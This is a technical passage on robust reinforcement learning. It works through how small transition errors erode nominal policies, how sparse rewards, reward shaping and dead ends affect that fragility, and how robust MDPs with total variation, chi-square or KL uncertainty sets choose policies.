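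This agrees with a general result in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* by Yang, Chen and Chi (2026). They prove that some policy that is optimal for the nominal kernel loses at most σH₀ of its average reward under any kernel within total variation distance σ of the nominal one. H₀ is the *bias span*, roughly the most total reward that an agent can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one. In the two-state example with returns, H₀ is 10 and σ is 0.01, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the worst-case loss. H₀ plays a role similar to that of 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted bounds, but it measures how long recovery takes. Ortner studies error bounds for estimated Markov chains that use related quantities, such as the average time to get from one state to another.

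Yang and colleagues have to assume that under every policy and every allowed kernel, the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. If the return probability were 0.01 instead of 0.1, a kernel within the allowed distance could make return impossible. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by limiting the error in proportion to the smallest positive transition probability. In their two-state test problem, the limit is one eighth of that probability. A larger error can cut one state off from the other, even if it is still proportional to that probability, and the long-run average reward then depends on where the agent starts.

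Chen and colleagues measure errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and similar quantities. This divergence is infinite if the perturbed kernel allows a transition that the nominal kernel rules out, so the kernels in their sets can weaken or remove existing transitions but never add new ones. A step that is certain in the nominal model is therefore certain in all of them, and this kind of analysis does not cover a slip that the model left out.

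### Transitions that appear or disappear

A similar jump can occur in the probability of ever reaching a goal. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives an example in which, at each step, the agent moves from its initial state to the goal with probability p, moves to a dead end with probability p², and otherwise stays in the initial state. If p is positive, the agent eventually leaves the initial state, and its chance of ending at the goal is p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p). This chance is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as p shrinks toward 0. At p = 0, however, the agent never leaves, so its chance is 0.

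When an agent can try indefinitely, each try can end in one of two exits: reaching the goal or getting permanently stuck elsewhere. The agent's chance of eventually reaching the goal depends on the ratio of the two exit probabilities, not on their size. If both are positive, a small relative change in each changes the ratio only slightly. But if one is zero, an arbitrarily small absolute increase can change the ratio completely.

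For this reason, Meggendorfer and colleagues introduce a *constant-support assumption*, which requires all kernels to allow the same transitions and differ only in their probabilities. They prove that values are then continuous in the probabilities, even without discounting. They consider the assumption realistic when the possible outcomes of each action are known and only their probabilities are uncertain. A simulator that leaves out slipping violates the assumption, because the real kernel has a transition that the nominal one lacks.

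The assumption is sufficient for continuity but not necessary. The slips in the two-route example are new transitions, yet the chance of completing the chain is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is continuous at δ = 0. The agent passes each chain state only once, so it has at most n chances to slip. A jump requires unlimited chances, as in a loop that the agent never leaves in the nominal model. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes a comparable jump when the policy changes slightly and the kernel stays the same. The two jumps are related because slightly changing a policy's action probabilities also changes the transition probabilities of the Markov chain it induces.

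### One shared error or many separate ones

The calculations so far use a known slip probability. In practice the planner may be unsure of it, and then it matters whether the unknown probability can differ from step to step or is the same for all steps. Suppose a cart must cross 100 planks, and the slip probability is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02. The average is 0.01 whether the value is drawn separately for each plank or once for all of them.

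If the planks vary independently, each crossing succeeds with an average probability of 0.99, and the cart completes the route with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. This is the same as for a known slip probability of 0.01. But if all the planks share one property, such as the grip of the cart's tyres, then either all of them are safe or all of them are slippery. The cart completes the route with probability

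½ × 1 + ½ × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57.

Shared uncertainty gives a higher success probability because (1 − δ)ⁿ is convex in δ. Eliminating slips raises the chance of success more than doubling the slip probability lowers it, and the difference grows with the length of the route. Over 500 planks, the cart succeeds half the time if the slip probability is shared, and less than 1% of the time if the planks vary independently.

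A planner that replaces an uncertain slip probability with its average therefore gets the success rate right when the planks are independent, but underestimates it when they share the same uncertainty. Averaging is justified when the environment picks each distribution at random, because one can then combine that choice and the random transition into a single step of an ordinary MDP (Meggendorfer et al.). This requires a new choice at every step, so it does not work for tyre grip, which stays the same for the whole route.

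Even with shared uncertainty, the planner in the two-route example should go right, since the expected value of going left is only 1.01 × 0.566, or about 0.57.

The planner also learns more from a trial when the uncertainty is shared. One slip proves that the tyres are slippery. One complete crossing of the 100 planks raises the probability that the cart never slips from 50% to 88%, and three raise it to 99.8%. A trial provides much less information when the planks are independent, because most routes contain about 50 slippery planks and have a success rate near 0.37. Shared uncertainty also links the results of different carts more closely. If a hundred carts have the same tyres, either all arrive or about 87 are lost.

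## What sparse rewards contribute, and what they do not

Li and colleagues claim that sparseness is the key factor. One can test this by keeping the chain, the slips and the nominal total reward the same and changing only when the rewards arrive.

### One payment at the end or many along the way

Suppose an agent must complete a chain of n moves, where each move fails with probability δ and any failure ends the attempt. In the sparse version, the agent receives 1 for completing the last move. In the dense version, it receives 1/n at the start of each move and keeps what it has collected if a move fails. Without discounting, the expected total reward in both versions is 1 in the nominal model, where δ = 0.

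With slips, the sparse version is worth (1 − δ)ⁿ. In the dense version, the agent receives a given payment only if all the moves before it have succeeded, so the value is

(1/n) · [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻¹] = [1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ] / (nδ).

For δ = 0.01, the two versions keep the following shares of their nominal value:

| Moves n | One payment at the end | Equal payments along the way |
|---|---|---|
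| 10 | 0.904 | 0.956 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.790 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.199 |

On short chains, the dense version loses about half as much value as the sparse one. As chains get longer, the sparse version's value falls exponentially, while the dense version keeps roughly 1/(nδ) of its value, where n is the number of moves and δ is the chance of slipping on each move. An agent that slips once in a hundred moves makes about 100 moves before it slips, so on a chain of 500 moves it collects about a fifth of the dense version's payments. At that slip rate, the sparse version loses more than half its value on a chain of 69 moves, and the dense version does so on a chain of 160.

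Dense rewards do much less to protect the planner's choice. Suppose the left route has 100 moves and a nominal total reward of 1.01, spread equally over the moves, while the right route still gives 1. With a slip probability of one percent, left is worth 0.64, compared with 0.37 when the reward came all at once. Left is still the wrong choice, though choosing it now loses 0.36 instead of 0.63. The slip probability above which right becomes the better choice rises only from about ε/n to about 2ε/n, or from one slip in 10,000 moves to one in 5,000.

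The dense version also gives rewards earlier on average, which accounts for much of its advantage. For any schedule of rewards, the share of value retained is the average probability of reaching each reward, weighted by its size. A single reward after one move is as sparse as a single reward after a hundred, but it loses only one percent of its value. If the agent received the whole reward halfway along the 100-move chain, it would keep 0.605 of the nominal value, nearly as much as with equal rewards. On the 500-move chain, a single reward at the halfway point would keep only 0.081, compared with 0.199 for equal rewards. Spreading the rewards matters more there because the agent often collects the early ones even though it almost never reaches the end.

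The same formulas hold with discounting if each payment grows to offset its delay, as the final reward does in Li and colleagues' example. If the payments stay constant, the dense version does better. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it keeps at least half of its nominal value however long the chain is, because discounting already makes the payments the agent is likely to miss worth little.

### Wrong choices with frequent rewards

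Two published proofs that nominal planning can fail use rewards that arrive at nearly every step. One is Dong and colleagues' proof that the nominal optimal policy can do worse than picking actions at random.

The problem has three states and lasts H steps. In the first step, the agent chooses between two actions, a₀ and a₁, and receives no reward. It then moves to a good state or a bad state and stays there. The good state gives a reward of 1/(H − 1) at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, and the bad state gives −1/(H − 1), so the return is either 1 or −1. In the nominal model, a₀ leads to the good state with probability b, slightly above one half, and a₁ leads there with probability exactly one half. The expected return is therefore 2b − 1 for a₀ and 0 for a₁.

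The perturbed model moves a probability of ρ/2 from the good state to the bad one when the agent takes a₀. This is an L1 distance of ρ, or a total variation distance of ρ/2. Action a₀ is then worth 2b − 1 − ρ, and a coin toss between the two actions is worth half of that. Once the value of a₀ is negative, the coin toss is better, and the difference is

½ + ρ/2 − b.

With b = 0.501 and ρ = 0.02, for example, a₀ falls from 0.002 to −0.018, and the coin toss is worth −0.009. Because b is above one half, the gap between the two policies is smaller than ρ/2. For the nominal policy to do worse than the coin toss by 0.4, the perturbation would have to move more than 40% of the probability. Dong and colleagues conclude that the nominal policy is "non-robust even under the slightest perturbation". This is true of how the policy ranks against others, but its loss is no larger than the perturbation.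 The loss shrinks as the radius shrinks, but not as the task gets longer.

The proof also changes only the probabilities of a₀. The paper's main definition of an uncertainty set allows an error of the same size for every action. If a₁ got worse by the same amount, it would be worth −ρ, and a₀ would still be better. The paper also defines a set that limits the total error across the actions in a state, so an adversary could apply all of the error to a₀. The two-route example has the same asymmetry, since only the left route has slips.

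The other proof is by Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. Their problem has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent starts in state 0. Going left keeps it in state 0 with no reward, while going right moves it to state 1 with a reward of −100γ/99. In state 1, going right gives a reward of 1 and, in the nominal model, keeps the agent there, so it can receive 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the first move right has a reward of −1, and always going right has a value of 98.

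In their second model, going right in state 1 sends the agent back to state 0. An agent that always goes right now pays 1, receives 1 a step later, pays again, and so on. Discounting makes each receipt worth slightly less than the payment before it, so the total is −0.50. The optimal robust policy for this pair of models is to stay in state 0, which is worth 0 in both. The gap between the two policies' worst cases is

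γ / [99(1 − γ²)] ≥ γ / [198(1 − γ)].

This gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as does the highest possible value. Panaganti and Kalathil infer that the nominal policy can be as bad as an arbitrary policy "in an order sense". But the gap's constant of proportionality is small. At γ = 0.99, the gap is 0.50 when the highest possible value is 100. The robust policy avoids this gap, but its value in the nominal model is 98 lower than the nominal policy's.

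The two models are also as far apart as they can be, with a total variation distance of 1, because a transition that is certain in one is impossible in the other. If going right in state 1 sent the agent back only 1% of the time, always going right would be worth about 96 instead of 98. It would still be better than staying in state 0 until the agent was sent back about 99% of the time.

So neither proof combines a small error with a large loss, as the long chain does. But this combination is also possible with frequent rewards. In Lobel and Parr's two-state pair, the agent receives 1 at every step until it slips into a state with no reward. Suppose the agent can instead choose, at the start, a safe option that gives 0.99 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the risky option is worth 100 in the nominal model and the safe one 99. If the agent slips one percent of the time, the risky option is worth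 only 50.25, while the safe one is worth 99. The planner, having chosen the risky option, loses nearly half of the highest possible value, although every reward lies between 0 and 1 and both options give a reward at every step until the agent slips.

### Dead ends, delays and restarts

Sparse rewards are not sufficient for such a failure either. Suppose the only reward is again at the end of the chain, but a slip leaves the agent where it is, so it can try again. Each move then takes 1/(1 − δ) attempts on average, and the whole chain takes an average of n/(1 − δ) steps. For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, that is about 101 steps.

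If a slip sends the agent back to the beginning of the chain, it has to make n successful moves in a row. Let Eₙ be the expected number of steps this takes. The agent first needs Eₙ₋₁ steps to make n − 1 successful moves in a row. It then tries one more move, and with probability δ it has to start again. Therefore

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + δEₙ, which gives Eₙ = [(1 − δ)⁻ⁿ − 1] / δ.

For n = 100 this is 173 steps, and for n = 500 it is about 15,100.

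The next table compares both cases with permanent slips. The share of value kept is the average of γ^(T − n), where γ = 0.99 is the discount factor and T is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the reward. A run that never reaches the reward counts as zero.

| Effect of a slip | Expected steps, n = 100 | Expected steps, n = 500 | Value kept, n = 100 | Value kept, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
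| The attempt ends | 63% of runs never arrive | 99% of runs never arrive | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| The agent loses one step | 101 | 505 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The agent returns to the start | 173 | about 15,100 | 0.64 | 0.013 |

On a 500-move chain, an agent that can retry keeps 95% of the value of a single reward at the end, while one that cannot recover keeps only 20%, even if it receives equal rewards along the way. Restarts are less harmful than dead ends on the 100-move chain but nearly as bad on the 500-move chain. An agent that restarts can always reach the reward eventually, but by then discounting has removed most of its value.

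Many slips undo some of the agent's progress without sending it back to the start. If each slip sets the agent back m moves, its average progress per step is about 1 − δ − mδ. With δ = 0.01 and m = 10, this is 0.89, so 100 moves take about 112 steps. With m = 99, the average progress is zero because the setbacks cancel out the successful moves, and the time to finish a long chain grows much faster than its length. Small errors can therefore do little harm even when rewards are sparse, as long as the typical setback is much smaller than 1/δ moves.

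Li and colleagues' phrase "key ingredient" describes the dead ends better than the sparse reward. In their example with 100 moves, giving equal rewards along the way reduces the loss from 0.63 to 0.36, while allowing the agent to retry reduces it to 0.00015, even though the reward is as sparse as before. Sparseness makes the damage from dead ends worse, especially on long chains, where it raises the loss from 80% to more than 99%.

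### Why reward shaping leaves the fragility in place

Sparse rewards slow learning, which is a separate problem from fragility. A maze with one reward and no dead ends can be very hard to learn, but a finished policy for it may tolerate slips well.

The usual remedy for slow learning is *reward shaping*, which adds rewards to guide the learner. In *potential-based* shaping, the designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential. In tasks with a single goal, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, the potential usually estimates how close a state is to the goal. Each transition from s to s′ then pays an additional

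F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that this addition does not change which policies are optimal. Shaping makes the reward signal dense, but a short proof shows that, unlike equal rewards, it does not reduce the loss from slips.

Consider any run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

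Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. Everything between the first and last potentials cancels because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains, each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added. If the run continues forever, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer can remove this term by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀).

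The calculation contains no probabilities. It holds for each run separately, so it also holds for the average over runs, whatever the policy π and the kernel P:

V_shaped(s; π, P) = V(s; π, P) − Φ(s).

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) likewise notes that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition dynamics. The equation also implies that, in the two-route example, shaping lowers the values of left and right by the same Φ(S₀), with or without slips. Shaping therefore doesn't change the nominal margin, the loss from choosing left, or the slip probability at which the choice flips. Each policy's worst value over any set of kernels also shifts by the same constant, so a robust planner would make the same choice with or without shaping.

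*Reward Shaping* (2023), which proves the result by working backwards from the last step, adds that a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal after shaping. The notes trace the method to work by Porteus in 1975. They also cite Wiewiora's result that a learner can get the advantages of shaping by adding the potential to its initial estimates of action values instead of changing the rewards. This fits the view that shaping helps learning without altering the task.

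A chain of 100 moves shows what happens to shaping rewards after a slip. The example has no discounting, and the potential rises by 0.01 with each completed move, from 0 at the first state to 0.99 before the last move. The end of the chain and the side states are terminal and have potential 0. Each of the first 99 moves then gives a reward of 0.01. The last move gives 0.02, the original reward of 1.01 minus the accumulated potential of 0.99. The total for completing the chain is still 1.01.

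In the nominal model, this looks like a dense series of nearly equal rewards. But an agent that slips on its 60th move has collected 0.59 and loses all of it, because the potential drops to zero. Every run that slips therefore has a return of exactly zero, as it did before shaping, and the route is still worth 0.37. If the agent could keep its earlier rewards, the route would be worth 0.63. The two reward schemes differ only in what the agent receives when it slips, and the nominal model contains no slips, so their returns in that model are identical.

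### Conditions on shaping

Reward shaping can change which terminal state an agent prefers if the terminal states have nonzero potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the agent receives 1000γ for reaching the zero-reward state and 100 + 10γ for reaching the other, so it prefers the zero-reward state whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting both terminal potentials to zero removes the problem.

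This mistake is easy to make when slips end the run. If a designer bases the potential on distance to the dock, the drainage channel right beside it gets a high value, and a cart that falls in keeps a large bonus. The shaped return then looks less sensitive to slips, but the cart doesn't reach the dock any more often.

A similar problem can arise when the reward depends only on the current state and action. According to the notes on reward shaping, the shaping term then has to use the expected potential of the next state, which depends on the kernel. Suppose a designer calculates this expectation once, from a nominal model without slips. In the 100-move chain, the agent would receive 0.01 for each attempted move, even if it slipped. Its average shaped return in the real environment would be about 0.63, although it would reach the end in only 37% of runs.

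The potential must meet these conditions, but it need not be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes that the ordering of policies stays the same even if the potential is wrong. A bad potential can still slow learning.

The cancellation also removes the incentive to collect bonuses in a loop. If an agent on a bicycle receives a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away, it can earn more by riding in circles than by arriving. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some steps in a loop can still have positive potential-based rewards, but that no policy can raise its total return by looping.

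The invariance applies to exact values and optimal policies, but a learning algorithm may find neither. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) compares potential-based rewards with rewards added directly for training a simulated humanoid to run, and notes that in practice the choice of function approximation and exploration method can keep an agent from reaching the true optimum in a reasonable time. Two learners with different potentials may therefore learn different policies, and one policy may tolerate slips better than the other. The same can happen if several policies are optimal in the nominal model, because shaping may affect which one the learner finds. Neither effect is a reason to expect shaping to favour the more robust policy.

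### Partial credit and checkpoints

Real partial credit changes the task because the agent keeps its earlier rewards after a slip. Ng and colleagues proved that, among rewards added to transitions, only the potential-based form preserves the optimal policies without further assumptions about the rewards and transitions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates this result. A bonus that the agent keeps after failing can therefore make a different policy optimal.

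Partial credit is appropriate when unfinished work has value. If a cart delivers a parcel after each of 100 planks and falls off the 61st, it has delivered 60 parcels, and the reward should reflect that. If it must carry a single parcel across all 100 planks and falls at the same point, it has delivered nothing. Giving the second cart a reward of 0.6 would raise its score without improving its chance of arriving.

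A dense reward could even lead a fully informed planner to make the wrong choice, because it makes a long route look less fragile than it is. Suppose the planner knows that the single-parcel cart slips on one percent of planks, and that a safe alternative is worth 0.5. With a reward of 1 only for delivery, crossing the planks is worth 0.37, so the planner takes the alternative. With partial credit along the way, crossing is worth 0.63, so the planner sends the cart across.

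A checkpoint, in contrast, changes what happens after a slip but not the reward. On a chain of 500 moves where every slip sends the agent back to the start, the agent needs about 15,100 steps on average to finish. If it could restart from the last multiple of 100 moves instead, it would need about 866 steps on average, 173 for each of the five stretches of 100 moves. The slip probability and the single reward at the end are the same in both cases.

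## How robust planning chooses a policy

Adding a checkpoint changes the environment. A planner that has to take the environment as it is can still choose a different route, if it allows for steps failing more often than its model predicts. Robust planning does this by replacing the single nominal kernel with an *uncertainty set* 𝒫 of possible kernels and judging each policy by its return under the worst of them. A *robust MDP* is the problem

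max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ],

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted return of policy π under kernel P. The inner minimum is the policy's *robust value*. If 𝒫 contains only the nominal kernel, this is ordinary planning.

Dong and colleagues trace the framework to Satia and Lave (1973) and credit dynamic programming methods for solving it to two separate 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The problem is like a game in which the planner first commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the kernel in 𝒫 that gives that policy its lowest value. The opponent is only a way of describing this minimum, so the method does not assume that the environment is hostile.

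In the two-route example, a set of two kernels is enough to change the decision. With 100 exposed steps, left is worth 1.01 under the nominal kernel and 0.37 if moves slip one percent of the time, so its robust value is 0.37. Right is worth 1 under both kernels, so the robust planner chooses right. Realistic sets contain infinitely many kernels, so the planner needs a method for finding the worst one.

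### Why the general problem is hard

For some sets of possible transition probabilities, finding the worst case is intractable even for one fixed policy. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that robust MDPs are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time.

Grand-Clément presents a proof that finding the worst kernel can be NP-hard even when the agent has no choice of actions. A courier moves between towns and receives a reward of 1 on each visit to the depot. An opponent chooses the transition probabilities to keep the courier away from the depot for as long as possible. It may use only existing roads, and for each town, the probabilities of arriving from all towns must sum to 1. Under this condition, the average time between depot visits is at most the number of towns. The return is lowest if every trip takes exactly that long, which requires a round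 trip that visits every town once. Finding the worst kernel would therefore show whether the road map contains such a round trip, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

The condition on arrivals causes the difficulty because it links the transitions out of different towns. Without it, the opponent could treat each town separately when deciding where the courier goes next.

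### Rectangular uncertainty sets

A set is *rectangular* if the opponent can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. Its choices for different actions in the same state are also independent if the set is *(s,a)-rectangular*, but may be linked if it is only *s-rectangular*. In both cases, an error in one state does not reduce the error allowed in another, so in the two-route example the opponent can make all 100 moves slip at the maximum rate.

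Rectangularity makes a fixed policy easy to evaluate because the opponent's problem is then also an MDP, which can be solved with a Bellman equation. As Grand-Clément explains, this MDP's states are the original states, its actions are the allowed distributions, and its rewards are the agent's rewards with the sign reversed.

The two kinds of rectangularity can lead to different policies. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a reward of 1 with probability p, the second leads to the same reward with probability 1 − p, and each otherwise leads to an empty room. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the set of possible transition probabilities is s-rectangular. An agent that always takes the same door gets 0 in the worst case, but an agent that tosses a coin reaches the reward half the time whatever p is. In an (s,a)-rectangular set with the same range for each door,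 the opponent could make both doors lead to the empty room, so the coin would not help. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state.

Memory can help the agent when intermediate probabilities are excluded. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and never changes, and the agent returns to the doors after each visit to a room. It can toss a coin the first time, see where it ends up, and choose the correct door from then on. In Grand-Clément's version of this problem, with γ = 0.9, that policy guarantees a return of 4.29, while the best policy without memory guarantees 2.37. If p can also take values in between, memory no longer helps, because the opponent can set p = ½ and leave the agent nothing to learn. More generally, if an s-rectangular set is closed and *convex* (it contains all mixtures of its members), some policy without memory is optimal.

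For such sets, Grand-Clément also proves that it makes no difference whether the planner or the opponent moves first. The set therefore contains a pessimistic kernel for which the robust policy is optimal in the ordinary sense, though policies that are not robust can also be optimal for that kernel. With p = ½, for example, every way of choosing a door is optimal, but only the coin toss is robust.

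### The robust Bellman equation

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the best achievable robust values satisfy

V(s) = maxₐ min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s,a) is the list of allowed distributions for that state and action. The only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation is the minimum. *Robust value iteration* solves the equation by starting with any guess for the values, computing the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the next guess, and repeating.

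This converges because each round multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, their right-hand sides differ by at most γd for any given action and distribution. The minimum over distributions preserves this limit, because if each number in one list is within γd of its counterpart in another, the smallest numbers in the two lists also differ by at most γd. The same is true of the maximum over actions. All guesses therefore converge to the same solution, and after t rounds the error is at most γᵗ times the initial error. With γ = 0.99, 459 rounds are enough to reduce the error by a factor of 100, as in ordinary value iteration.

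Grand-Clément points out that this argument doesn't use rectangularity. The iteration also converges for non-rectangular sets, but the value it converges to may not be the worst-case return of any policy.

The planner can stop once a round changes no value by more than (1 − γ)η, because all values are then within η of the solution. A policy based on these values loses at most 2ηγ/(1 − γ) relative to the optimum. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.198, so guaranteeing the correct choice between two nearly equal routes may require very accurate values.

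### The worst distribution in a total variation set

Each round has to find the minimum over 𝒫(s,a). If this set contains all distributions within total variation distance σ of the nominal one, the planner can do so as follows:

1. For each state s′, compute its worth as a next state, w(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′).
2. Find the state with the lowest worth, including states with a nominal probability of zero.
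3. Remove probability from the state with the highest worth. If it runs out, continue with the next highest, until the total removed is σ.
4. Add the removed probability to the state with the lowest worth and compute the expected worth.

Moving probability from a better state to a worse one lowers the expected worth by the amount moved times the difference in worth between the two states, so the opponent does the most damage by moving it from the best states to the worst. Suppose three next states are worth 10, 6 and 1, with nominal probabilities of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, and the radius is 0.1. The opponent moves all 0.05 from the best state and 0.05 from the second to the worst, which gives probabilities of 0, 0.70 and 0.30. The expected worth falls from 5.2 to 4.5.

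Dong and colleagues give an equivalent formula that replaces the search over distributions with a search for a single number η. In total variation terms, the worst expected worth is the maximum over η of

η − σ · (η − w_min)₊ − Σₛ′ P₀(s′) · (η − w(s′))₊,

where P₀ is the nominal distribution, w_min is the lowest worth and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, the maximum is at η = 6, the worth of the last state from which the opponent takes probability, and the formula gives 6 − 0.5 − 1 = 4.5.

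### The two-route chain, worked backwards

In the example by Li and colleagues, slips can occur only on the n moves along the chain. A matching uncertainty set has radius σ at the n chain states and radius 0 everywhere else. Because the chain has no loops, the planner can find the exact robust values by working backwards from the final reward.

At the last chain state, success is worth (1 + ε)γ⁻ⁿ and the side state is worth 0. The opponent moves probability σ from success to the side state, which leaves (1 − σ)(1 + ε)γ⁻ⁿ. At each earlier chain state, the opponent again moves σ to a side state, so the value is γ(1 − σ) times the value of the next chain state. With γ = 0.99, n = 100 and ε = σ = 0.01, this gives:

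| State | Nominal value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Chain state 100 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| Chain state 99 | 2.73 | 2.68 |
| Chain state 51 | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| Chain state 1 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| Start, going left | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| Start, going right | 1 | 1 |

The two columns are nearly equal close to the reward, but the difference grows toward the start, where left has a robust value of (1 + ε)(1 − σ)ⁿ. This is the earlier formula for a known slip probability with σ in place of δ, because the worst kernel in the set has the highest allowed slip probability at every step. The planner therefore switches to right when σ exceeds about ε/n, the threshold derived earlier. With σ = 0.0001, for example, it goes left for chains of up to 99 exposed moves and right for longer ones.

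If the planner applied the same radius to every state and action, the step from the start into the chain could fail too. Left would then be worth (1 + ε)(1 − σ)ⁿ⁺¹, and with σ = 0.0001 the planner would switch to right when the chain was one move shorter. Right would still be worth 1, because the agent receives that reward for choosing the action, wherever it ends up.

Slips act like extra discounting, so a robust planner with this uncertainty set values the chain as an ordinary planner would with a discount factor of γ(1 − σ), or 0.9801, apart from the exact exponent at the final reward. This shortens the planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − discount factor), from 100 steps to about 50. The same happens whenever nominal transitions are certain and the worst state has value 0.

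### Uncertainty sets that leave out new slips

The result depends on how the planner measures the distance between distributions. Panaganti and Kalathil define three uncertainty sets, based on total variation and two other measures:

- chi-square: Σₛ′ (P(s′) − P₀(s′))² / P₀(s′),
- Kullback–Leibler (KL): Σₛ′ P(s′) · log [ P(s′) / P₀(s′) ].

Here P is the perturbed distribution and P₀ is the nominal one. Both formulas divide by the nominal probability, so a chi-square set with a finite radius, like a KL set, excludes every distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under P₀.

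Every transition in the nominal two-route model is certain, so a chi-square or KL set of any finite radius around it contains only the nominal kernel. A planner using such a set would go left and compute a robust value of 1.01, although the route could fail almost every time. The policy would appear to lose nothing in the worst case. A total variation set with a radius of 0.01 includes the slips.

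Giving slips a small positive probability in the nominal model only partly solves this. The next table shows the radius at which each set first includes a slip probability of 0.01:

| Nominal slip probability | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0019 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.036 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 0.01 | none | none |

The KL radius grows slowly as the nominal probability falls, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the changed probability to the nominal one. But a radius large enough for rare slips can be far too large for other transitions. For example, a KL radius of 0.082 would also allow a fair coin to land heads 70% of the time.

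The direction of the KL divergence also matters. With P and P₀ exchanged in the formula, a new slip with probability δ has divergence −log(1 − δ), which is about 0.01 for δ = 0.01. A set based on this reversed divergence would include the slip.

Chi-square and KL sets are suitable if the planner knows which outcomes are possible and is uncertain only about their probabilities. In one of Panaganti and Kalathil's test problems, a gambler bets on a coin with a nominal heads probability of 0.6. Both outcomes are possible, so a chi-square set includes coins that are less likely to land heads.

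Total variation sets can be too permissive, because they let the opponent move the agent from any state to the worst state in the whole model. In a model of a large building, the opponent could move a robot from the ground floor to a stairwell on the fifth when its wheel slips. A designer who knows which failures are physically possible can restrict the set to those. A total variation set can add missing transitions but not missing states. If the courtyard model had no state for the channel, the opponent could only send the cart to the worst state in the model.

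### Choosing the radius from data

Suppose an engineer has tested a step 100 times without a slip. If the slip probability were 0.03, the chance of seeing no slips would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The data therefore rule out slip probabilities above about 0.03 at 95% confidence, but nothing below that. In general, N trials without a slip give an upper limit on the slip probability of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N, at the same confidence level.

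The chance of completing a chain of 100 moves that each slip 3% of the time is also 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So if the engineer has tested every move on the chain 100 times without a slip, a robust planner with a radius of 0.03 values the left route at only 0.05.

One of Grand-Clément's exercises shows that if a set with such a radius contains the true kernel, the policy's real return cannot be below its robust value, because the robust value is the policy's lowest return over all kernels in the set. So if a procedure for building sets from data captures the true kernel 95% of the time, the robust value is a valid lower limit on the real return at least 95% of the time.

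This guarantee requires the set to contain the true probabilities of all uncertain transitions at once. If 100 moves are tested separately, each with a 5% chance of error, at least one error is likely. The planner can keep the total chance of error to at most 5% by allowing each move only 0.05%, but the radius after 100 clean trials of a move then rises from 0.03 to 0.073.

An (s,a)-rectangular set can also make poor use of the data. As explained earlier, about 300 complete crossings without a slip are enough to justify going left when ε = 0.01. But after 301 such crossings of the 100-move chain, each move has had only 301 trials, so the upper limit on its slip probability is about 0.0099. The rectangular set allows all 100 moves to reach this limit together, which gives left a robust value of 0.37, so the planner goes right. To go left, it would need about 30,100 trials of every move without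 a slip, even at the less strict confidence level of 95% per move. The set includes kernels that the 301 crossings practically rule out, since a chain that succeeds 37% of the time would almost never produce 301 successes in a row. Sets that are not rectangular can exclude such combinations.

In Panaganti and Kalathil's method, the planner estimates the nominal kernel from simulated transitions, but the radius is a separate design parameter. It represents the difference between the simulator and the real system, and more simulated data cannot reduce that difference.

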